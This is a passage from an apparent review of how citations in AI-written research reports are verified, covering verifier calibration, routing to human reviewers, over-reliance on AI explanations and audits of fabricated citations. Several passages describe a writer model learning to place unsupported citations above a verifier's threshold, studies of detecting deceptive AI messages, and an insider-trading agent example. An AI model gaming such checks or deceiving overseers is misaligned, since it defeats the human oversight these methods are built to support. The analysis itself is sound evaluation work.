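Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact claims close to the hardest case. The source contradicts the claim in all 71 cases, so the test doesn't cover citations to sources that are on the right subject but never mention the point. Verma's verifiers missed that kind of citation most often.

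They advise recalibrating by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the new system. That sample would leave out the highest-scoring unsupported citations, because the verifier had accepted them. Every score in the sample would be at or below the old threshold, so recalibrating on it could never raise the threshold, and could not have raised it from 0.42 to 0.83. The sample has to come from all the citations, which takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. If 10% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means labelling about 990.

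*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) found a similar failure when it calibrated a check of mathematical reasoning on arithmetic and then applied it to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The error rate was 14.8%, against a target of 5%. Bedi and colleagues, however, found their method fairly robust to document length. When they calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones, only one of five collections exceeded the 15% target, at 17.5%.

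A writer trained to avoid flags can break the guarantee by learning which unsupported citations score above the threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a milder version of this by replacing some true claims in AI answers with plausible false ones. Their program deletes low-scoring claims instead of flagging them. As the share of false claims rose, the share of answers left with only true claims fell well below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data fixed this, but it made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty. The fix also requires knowing roughly how many such claims to expect, and an operator facing a real adversary would not know that.

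### How many good citations get flagged

The conformal guarantee covers only unsupported citations. A verifier that assigned scores at random could catch 90% of them by flagging about 90% of all citations.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) scored answers mainly by how similar their meaning was to the source, and set thresholds to catch 95% of unsupported answers. When the errors were artificial, made by swapping answers between questions, the method flagged no supported answers. On a set of errors from ChatGPT, it caught 94.5% of the unsupported answers but also flagged every supported one. When GPT-4o-mini judged a sample directly, it flagged 7% of the supported answers and caught 67% of the unsupported ones. At about that catch rate, the similarity method would have flagged 78% of the supported answers.

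A better verifier therefore reduces the human work needed to keep the same promise. Bedi and colleagues applied the same 15% limit to several verifiers on summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-5-mini had to flag 13.7% of sentences, the small specialised model AlignScore had to flag 66.3%, and Qwen3.5-4B had to flag all of them. The flag rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. GPT-5-mini's 13.7% was for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose to 62.0% for summaries by GPT-5. An operator should measure the flag rate on the writing model's actual output before promising a catch rate.

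### Weighing a miss against a review

The choice of threshold ultimately depends on what a missed error costs compared with a review. Let $M$ be the cost of missing an unsupported citation and $R$ the cost of having a person review a flag. Assume for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. In the 200-citation example, the total cost is

$$28.8R + 9.2M \text{ with AttrScore-3B} \qquad 115.6R + 1.6M \text{ with GPT-4o}$$

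GPT-4o is the better choice when the 7.6 extra errors it catches are worth more than the 86.8 extra reviews, which happens when a miss costs more than about 11 reviews. Comparing these with checking nothing, which costs $20M$, and checking everything, which costs $200R$, gives the cheapest option at each price:

| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.7 | Review nothing |
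| 2.7 to 11 | Review AttrScore-3B's flags |
| 11 to 53 | Review GPT-4o's flags |
| More than 53 | Review every citation |

If a review takes five minutes and a missed error later takes up two hours of someone's time, a miss takes as much time as 24 reviews, and GPT-4o's 116 flags are worth reviewing. The break-even point depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 4 of the 200 citations were unsupported, GPT-4o's extra false alarms would be worth reviewing only if a miss took more time than about 58 reviews.

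With a graded score, the operator can make the same comparison for each citation. If $p$ is the probability that a citation with a given score is unsupported, reviewing it pays when

$$p > \frac{R}{M}$$

If preventing one miss is worth 24 reviews, any citation with more than about a 4% chance of being unsupported should be flagged. This probability, $p$, has to be estimated from labelled citations by the same writer, because a score of 0.9 rarely means exactly a 10% chance of error. If reviewers recognise only a share $h$ of the bad citations they see, each flag is less valuable and the cutoff rises to $R/(hM)$. The remedy for careless review is to improve it rather than flag fewer citations.

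The harm from missing a wrong citation also varies within a report. An error in a drug dose matters more than one in the year a hospital opened, so citations for doses should have a lower cutoff for flagging. Bedi and colleagues similarly recommend a stricter limit for discharge medication plans than for documents whose next reader will still check the source. People already make this kind of choice informally. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that peer reviewers said they had no time to check every reference and gave priority to those supporting important claims.

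Estimates of $R$ should come from timing real reviews. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians took an average of 11.4 minutes to review a summary without flags and 11.3 minutes with them. The flags drew their attention to more omissions but saved almost no time, perhaps because they still had to read the whole source. When reviewers have a fixed number of hours, the program can rank citations by $p \times M$ and give the reviewers as many from the top as they can check. The operator should then report the resulting catch rate, even if it is well below 90%.

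## Combining model verdicts with human reviewers

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the verifier's output can change which mistakes they make. Someone who sees "supported, 95% confident" beside a citation may read the source less carefully than someone who sees no verdict. An operator therefore has to decide which citations people review and how much of the verifier's output to show them.

*Confidence-based routing* accepts the verifier's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other citations to human reviewers. Flagging instead sends reviewers the citations that are probably unsupported. Suppose a verifier gives one citation a 2% chance of being supported and another a 55% chance. Flagging every citation below 42% would send only the first to a reviewer. Routing would accept the verifier's rejection of the first and send only the second, because its verdict on that one is more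 likely to be wrong.

### Sending the least certain verdicts to people

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. The verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Because the verifier searched for its own evidence, the experiment tested whether sentences were true, not whether a particular source supported them.

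The researchers ran the verifier 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the final one, and its share of the remaining outputs became the confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 outputs were "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.73. There were only two possible verdicts, so confidence could not fall below 0.5.

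The verifier was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also had 475 online workers check the sentences without AI help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority view of five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the verifier.)

Human reviewers were more accurate than the verifier on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (0.62 or below). Their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the verifier. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. In a later experiment, reviewers saw the verifier's search results and quoted evidence but not its verdicts. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the same 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

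A short formula reproduces both totals. Let $A$ be the verifier's accuracy on all sentences and $s$ the share sent to people. On that share, let $a$ be the verifier's accuracy and $h$ the people's. Then

$$A_{\text{combined}} = A + s(h - a)$$

Here $s$ is 280/1,918, or 0.146:

$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 89.3$$

$$87.7 + 0.146 \times (84.5 - 60.5) = 91.2$$

The second result differs from the published 91.3% only because of rounding.

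Routing works if people are more accurate than the verifier on the sentences they receive, even if they are less accurate overall. But it cannot correct the verifier's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that the verifier was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. In the best result, about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no reviewer saw.

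Much of the gain also comes from majority voting. Individuals who saw the evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. By the same formula, the total would have been 89.8% with one such reviewer per sentence. Reaching 91.3% took several ratings per sentence, at about four minutes each. A team with one reviewer per citation would probably see a smaller improvement.

The benefit of showing evidence is probably also smaller than the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% suggests. The two groups worked at different times, and people who had taken part before could join the later group, so practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which inflates both totals. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave some improvement, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

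### How much of the verifier's work to show

Researchers already had reason to be wary of AI explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true, using claims that people had written to be hard to check. Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages and 74% with a ChatGPT explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took about two and a half.

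The averages hid serious over-reliance on ChatGPT. When its answer was right, people with explanations scored 87% and people with passages 79%. When it was wrong, people with explanations scored only 35%, compared with 54% for those with passages and 49% for those with no help. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong labels from a model misled crowd workers, although the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes.

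Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. These are some of the results for individual reviewers on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy overall | When the verifier was right | When the verifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
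| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that raised reviewers' accuracy when the verifier was right without lowering it when the verifier was wrong. Adding reasoning and judgements helped more when the verifier was right but did much more harm when it was wrong. An overall judgement with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. A judgement alone lowered accuracy when the verifier was wrong too, but the drop could be due to chance.

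In the fourth row, a long list of search results seems to have helped people little until the verifier picked out the useful quotations. In the last row, people saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This form of debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the verifier was right. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest form of help. They had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might help more. Si and colleagues similarly found that explanations for and against each claim reduced over-reliance but made people no more accurate than the passages alone did.

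Jain and colleagues offered some reviewers double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. On claims the verifier had judged wrongly, those who saw its reasoning and judgements were still much less accurate than those who worked alone.

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the verifier is right. Let $q$ be the share of the reviewed verdicts that are right. With the figures in the table, reasoning and judgements beat evidence alone only when

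$$86q + 45(1-q) > 79.3q + 64(1-q)$$

This requires $q$ to be above 0.74. The same calculation with Si and colleagues' figures gives 0.70. But on the sentences that Jain and colleagues sent to people, the verifier was right only 60.5% of the time. Routing by confidence therefore sends people the cases in which explanations are most likely to mislead them. An explanation would probably help a reviewer on the sentences above the confidence threshold, where the verifier was right about 92% of the time, but the verifier did better than reviewers on those sentences.

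The passages a verifier quotes can be useful even when its verdict is wrong, because it may find the right passage and misread it. It can also choose misleading passages, and Jain and colleagues did not separate these cases. Their results show that the quotations from the verifier they tested were good enough to help, but another verifier's quotations might not be.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to a citation check. Participants judged facts that an AI system had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Each participant saw either the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation.

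Source paragraphs and model explanations both saved time. Participants given paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the whole article, while those given explanations missed more errors. The researchers had told the explaining model to justify the extracted answer, so explanations from an impartial verifier might do less harm. They also suggest giving people the whole source for complicated answers, because three paragraphs may leave out something important.

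### What changes with practice

Showing workers evidence no longer made a detectable difference in Jain and colleagues' final round, which drew on the same pool of workers after they had gained more experience of fact-checking. Without help, their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% and slightly better than the earlier group's accuracy with evidence. Showing them everything, including the verifier's judgements and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

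Routing still worked, bringing total accuracy to 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Experienced workers may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the verifier's quotations added little.

Even if passages stop improving an experienced reviewer's accuracy, they may let the reviewer check more citations. Every form of help in Jain and colleagues' study increased the time people spent on each sentence, but the people without help had no long document to read. A citation check is more like Irons and colleagues' experiment, in which the alternative to the paragraphs was the whole article, and the paragraphs saved time.

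### Two tests on other tasks

Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, also led two later projects that tried to extend its results beyond fact-checking. In one of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini on science questions, logic puzzles, long documents, web searches and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. On 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

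People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been 8.9 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. The available rules rarely identified those questions. On the tests of deception, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for some of the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. People mostly adopted the model's correct answers and seldom corrected its wrong ones. The researchers call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the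 stricter definition used here, because people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had done alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared human and AI answers to 3,957 questions from eight collections. Some questions asked for facts that people could look up, while others asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether a message from an AI system was deceptive. The majority answer from groups of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

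Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Sending every question to people would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. A routing rule improves on Sonnet alone only if it sends people more questions that only they get right than questions that only Sonnet gets right. A perfect rule would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

Combining human and model verdicts can improve accuracy more when their errors overlap less. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%, of the questions. The actual figure was 12.7% because questions that were hard for one were often hard for the other. Still, people's errors were less correlated with each model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini 3 Flash's (0.60). Always choosing correctly between the two models would have given 74.9% accuracy on the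 test questions, while always choosing correctly between people and either model would have given 78% to 79%. People were less accurate than a second model but were right on more of the questions the first model got wrong, which is a good reason to involve a person.

AI help removed much of that advantage. One form showed three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a reason, in random order and without confidence scores. The other used Gemini to divide the question into steps and answer the ones it was confident about. The published rates imply these results:

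| Help | People's accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Total with perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Steps prepared by Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

The steps raised people's average accuracy by two points, but with them people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Human review would therefore have improved on the model's accuracy less, even with a perfect routing rule.

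In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The question was whether the report was deceptive, and the gold label was "no" because the agent had disclosed the tips. Three people without help answered correctly. Three others, who read reasons for both answers, all chose "yes", although they were less confident. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a routing rule to send this question to people, so the combined system would have been right only with unassisted reviewers.

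Shi and colleagues tested routing between people and a model in 260 combinations of model, dataset, type of help and measure of confidence. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. Some combinations did better. For example, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people gained about 0.9 points across all the test questions.

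Confident errors again caused much of the problem. In 39 cases, every answer sampled from Sonnet accepted a dangerous robot task that people had correctly refused, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Adjusting the confidence scores to match the model's average accuracy doesn't fix this. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers a person should check.

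### Why the later gains were smaller

The type of task partly explains this. Ordinary people can check facts by looking them up, but not the answer to a logic puzzle or a specialist science question. Both later studies had better results on questions that required a web search. Xu and colleagues gained 1.6 points on these, which is only three of 180 questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, adding people raised Sonnet from 81.2% to about 86%. Switching to Gemini helped more, since it scored 89.2% alone, and adding people to it gained at most 0.4 points.

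The studies also differed in how well people did on the low-confidence questions. Jain and colleagues' verifier was usually right when it was confident, and people beat it by 10.8 points when it was not. On the 122 test questions where Xu and colleagues' model was least certain, the human majority scored 35.2% and the model 37.7%. This makes $h - a$ negative in the formula above, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered the overall score. Both later studies chose their thresholds on separate data, so their estimates of the gain are more trustworthy than Jain and colleagues'.

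The form of help matters just as much. Neither of Shi and colleagues' AI assistants could search the web. On the web-search questions, showing people Sonnet's candidate answers lowered their accuracy by 26 points, probably because many accepted a wrong candidate instead of looking for the answer. Each form of help was tested in a separate study without confirmed random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain some of the effect.

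Neither later study tested evidence without answers, the form of help that had worked best for Jain and colleagues, so the drop in corrections doesn't contradict the earlier result. Jain and colleagues also found that people over-relied on judgements that came with reasons. Shi and colleagues found much the same on a wider range of tasks, and they name evidence-only help as a promising next step.

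Routing low-confidence citations to people could plausibly improve citation checking by one or two points, but verifiers have improved since Jain and colleagues' experiment, so the gain may now be smaller. An operator can test this by having people judge a few hundred low-confidence citations and comparing their verdicts and the verifier's with careful gold labels. If people are no more accurate than the verifier on those citations, routing will not improve the results.

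### What a reviewer's screen should show

The reviewer's screen should start with the original sentence in its paragraph and the extracted claim below it, because claims that are each supported can still mislead when read together, as in the Eastmere example. It should then show the passages the verifier selected, with enough surrounding text to reveal any qualifications, and any passages that count against the claim. The reviewer should be able to open the full source with one click.

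Placing the passages on the screen matters because people often don't follow links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people opened at least one of an AI system's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people could open the evidence within the same window, and most named it as the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI system was right. They used it less when the system also explained its verdict. People reported for themselves what helped them, so these results don't show how much the evidence improved their decisions.

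Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the verifier's verdict, reasoning or confidence. Warren and colleagues call this *cognitive forcing*, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing it. None of the experiments described here tested it, but it would preserve an independent human judgement. It would also let the operator count how often reviewers change a right verdict to a wrong one after seeing the verifier's answer. If the reviewer and the verifier disagree, a second person could judge the same evidence, again without seeing either verdict. This approach might also suit the peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, who wanted help checking citations but were reluctant to rely fully on AI judgements.

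Some claims need a different review screen. If the verifier found no support, the reviewer needs the closest passages, a searchable copy of the source and a note of which parts the verifier read. For a multi-hop claim, the reviewer needs all the passages together and a list of the steps that connect them, with the answers left blank. In one of Shi and colleagues' collections, Gemini had filled in 96% of the steps before people saw them, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

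Hiding the verifier's verdict from reviewers won't help much if they can guess it, as they can when their queue contains only citations marked as unsupported. Adding a random sample of accepted citations, without identifying them, makes guessing harder. It also gives reviewers a chance to catch citations that the verifier wrongly accepted with high confidence, which they would otherwise never see.

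## Audits of cited reports written by AI

The number of bad citations a checker has to find depends on the system that wrote the report, and audits of real systems have found widely different rates. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports using the reports' citations, but Hirsch and colleagues tested one system whose citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed them.

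Reported rates vary partly because audits count different things. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit of seven models by Wu and colleagues, which found that cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, the same audit found about 30% of individual statements unsupported. The same text can score much worse when whole responses are counted. If each statement has an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of five-statement answers are fully supported.

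### Working links and weak support

The best-known figures come from *Cited but Not Verified*, a May 2026 audit of 14 models by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues. Their software extracts every inline citation from a report, fetches the cited page and tests whether the link works. Language models then judge whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim.

For the strongest commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the check of whether the page supported the claim. One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19.2% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Fewer than half of the open models produced a cited report in a single attempt.

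Onweller and colleagues also varied how many *tool calls*, such as web searches, two of the models made before writing:

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
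| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100% | 57.9% |

The paper gives the average drop as about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6). It attributes the drop to information overload, meaning that the models keep finding relevant pages but get worse at reporting what is in them.

### Testing the support figures

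Onweller and colleagues call their third measure factual accuracy, but a citation fails it whenever support for the claim is absent or uncertain, so a score of 39% doesn't mean that 61% of the claims are false. *Deep FinResearch Bench* gives examples of a claim that its source contradicts and a correct claim with an invalid citation. One report said that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the closing date as 3 November. Another correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed.

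*CompareDR* (2026) separates these cases. Its verifier can label a citation as supported, partial, contradicted or lacking sufficient material, and is instructed not to treat a failure to fetch a page as a contradiction. It also judges the claim itself separately, using all the available evidence. Under that scheme, the Synopsys claim could still be judged correct even though its citation would fail.

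The support rate also depends on how much of each page the verifier read. The relevance check received only the first 5,000 characters. The paper's abstract describes the support check as a comparison with "source content", which could mean the whole page or the same extract. If it was the extract, the verifier could have rated long pages as relevant but the claims citing them as unsupported, as in the table, even when the writer had read the pages correctly.

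Two other features of the method could lower the scores. The backward rule from the Eastmere example pairs some sources with claims the writer never meant them to support. Because the check tests each citation separately, a sentence that correctly combines information from three pages could also fail three times.

The verifier also makes errors. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it on 50 to 100 human judgements. If it had matched people on 45 of 50, its true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Goo and colleagues found that the share of citations judged unsupported varied three- to sixfold with the choice of verifier. Differences of a few points between the 14 models therefore probably mean little.

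The decline with more searching is harder to dismiss as verifier error. If the verifier is better than chance and its error rates are the same at every search depth, the earlier formula for flag rates implies that the true support rate fell at least as much as the measured one. A verifier that is equally strict at every depth could make all the scores too low without causing the decline.

However, the verifier's false rejection rate may well rise as the model runs more searches. After 150 searches, a model may cite longer documents, combine more sources in a sentence, or write more sentences before each citation. Each of these would cause more false rejections under this method, so part of the decline could come from the verifier's errors.

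The samples were also small at some depths. At two tool calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be as few as 11 citations out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Its fall from 45.9% at 10 calls to 16.7% at 150 is better supported, because the published percentages imply roughly a hundred citations or more at each of those depths. But nearly all of that fall came before 50 calls or after 100, and the rate at any one depth is less reliable than it would be with the same number of independent citations, because citations in the same report often share a fault.

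The best-supported conclusion is that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Plausible verifier error can't explain the whole gap between relevance and support, and other audits using different methods find the same thing. The table also shows no sign that more searching improves citations. The exact support rates are much less certain. The information overload explanation is also much less certain, because the experiment didn't test overload separately from the other changes that come with a longer search.

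An AI writer may benefit more from reading more of each source than from finding more sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent that can run on a personal device. When the agent saw more of each source it retrieved, the share of its cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. When it was given the correct sources, seeing more of each one raised the share from 37% to 58%, so having the right page did not help until the agent could read enough of it.

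### Tracing errors to an agent

A deep research system usually divides its work among several agents. A *searcher* condenses web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because a fact or its citation can go wrong at each handover. In August 2026 they published a method for finding where these errors arise, and applied it to the three top-ranked open systems on a popular benchmark.

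For each sentence whose citations fail, the method starts with the agent that wrote the final text and compares the sentence with what that agent received:

1. If nothing in the input fully supports the sentence, the agent *hallucinated* it.
2. If the support comes only from notes that had no citation, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. If the agent had cited evidence but gave no citation of its own, the error is *uncited output*.
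4. If it gave some of the necessary citations but not all, they are *insufficient*.
5. If the agent made none of these mistakes, the method follows the supporting passage back to the agent that wrote it and starts again.

The method reads the pages that the system saved while working, so paywalls and later edits don't count against the writer. These are the results for 20 research questions, with *citation recall* meaning the share of sentences needing citations whose citations support them:

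| System | Citation recall | Sampled orchestrator sentences with an error | Final errors traced to the orchestrator | Final errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 30.9% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 16.8% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 92.5% | 100% | 95% |

More than two thirds of AI-Q's failures were citation mistakes, in which the agent had support for the sentence but mishandled the reference or relied on uncited notes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the identification numbers of another agent's notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, because its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them. A support rate alone would make AI-Q and MS-Agent appear to fabricate much more than they did, and it would not distinguish their citation mistakes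 from TrajectoryKit's invented statistics.

The 84.7% should be read with caution because the method works backward and stops at the first agent with a detectable mistake. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method blames the orchestrator and never examines the researcher. This rule may partly explain why AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences but received only 14.8% of the blame. Many of the researcher's mistakes may also never have reached the final report.

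The labels are moderately reliable. The method agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the human annotators. All 50 sentences in that test came from AI-Q.

Agents that handled one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. MS-Agent's searcher erred in 0.9% of its single-page summaries and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%, but AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a query together, erred in 62.0%. This is consistent with models struggling to combine many sources, although the systems also used different models.

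Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first and 69.6% with the second, with no loss of quality. The standard errors were between three and four points, so these gains could be due to chance. The extracts also raised citation precision, which penalises citations that don't help to support a sentence, from 87.6% to 94.1%, a somewhat more convincing improvement.

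### Keeping facts attached to their sources

Overall quality scores can hide these problems. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on general quality, despite all the invented statistics. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Chien-Sheng Wu (2026) audited reports with ClaimProbe, which divides a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. ClaimProbe measures hallucinations, claims credited to the wrong source, and *necessary-fact recall*, the share of the evidence's essential facts that appear in the report. Wu found that strong systems left out key evidence and misattributed claims even when their quality scores stayed stable.

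Measuring omissions improves on checking only the citations a report contains. In the earlier example of Tarnshire's vaccination figures, ClaimProbe could detect that a system had retrieved the household survey but did not use it, though it would still miss a survey the system had never found.

Wu's remedy, ClaimWriter, replaces only the last stage of a research system. It extracts facts from the sources, arranges them under an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. In three existing systems, it cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised recall of necessary facts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while largely preserving overall quality. When a source changed, ClaimWriter included the new facts in the revised report more often than other update methods did, and at lower cost.

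Wu's results and those of Hirsch and colleagues both suggest that systems lose accuracy when they write from summaries whose links to the sources have weakened. But Wu designed both the writer and the audit, and both work with claims linked to sources, which may account for some of the gain. A test with an independent verifier would show how much. Whatever the size of the gain, the links help human checkers, who don't have to guess which passage the writer relied on.

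### Newer models

The models in Onweller and colleagues' depth test are no longer the strongest available. Audits of newer models cover narrower tasks, but they still find citations that appear to support a claim more fully than they do. In the study of clinical answers by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 97.9% of its 658 claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for all 612 of its claims. A program that checked only whether the quotations were genuine would have passed nearly all of these claims. But most of Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support its claims, as the aspirin example illustrated.

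*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, on whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The systems often cited a real, related paper but exaggerated how closely it matched. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match (68%, with an uncertainty interval of 38% to 100%).

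When asked to check those claims themselves, the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This is useful, but they still accepted about a fifth of the errors. In a larger set of such errors, 58% to 90%, depending on the system, appeared in answers that also acknowledged that the question was open. A reader who checked only the overall conclusion of such an answer would have found it correct and missed the misdescribed paper.

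### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own. The primary account of the report's errors is GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which became news in June 2026. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in finding such errors, but it published its verdict on each of the report's 45 citations. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG then dropped the report, according to press coverage listed by the AI Incident Database.

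GPTZero judged each reference twice, once on whether it accurately described a real source and once on whether the best-matching source supported the claim. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doubtful, usually a wrong title (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
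| Hallucinated details (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Checking the references alone would have given reason to distrust the document as a whole, since 40 of the 45 had problems, but it would have been a poor guide to which claims were supported. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 with hallucinated details led to a real source that fully supported the claim.

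A verifier that read the matching sources would probably have caught several of the worst claims. The report said a Japanese railway company used AI agents to recommend journeys, but the closest source was a 2019 press release that never mentions AI. It also said the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents to manage energy, but the source was about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up.

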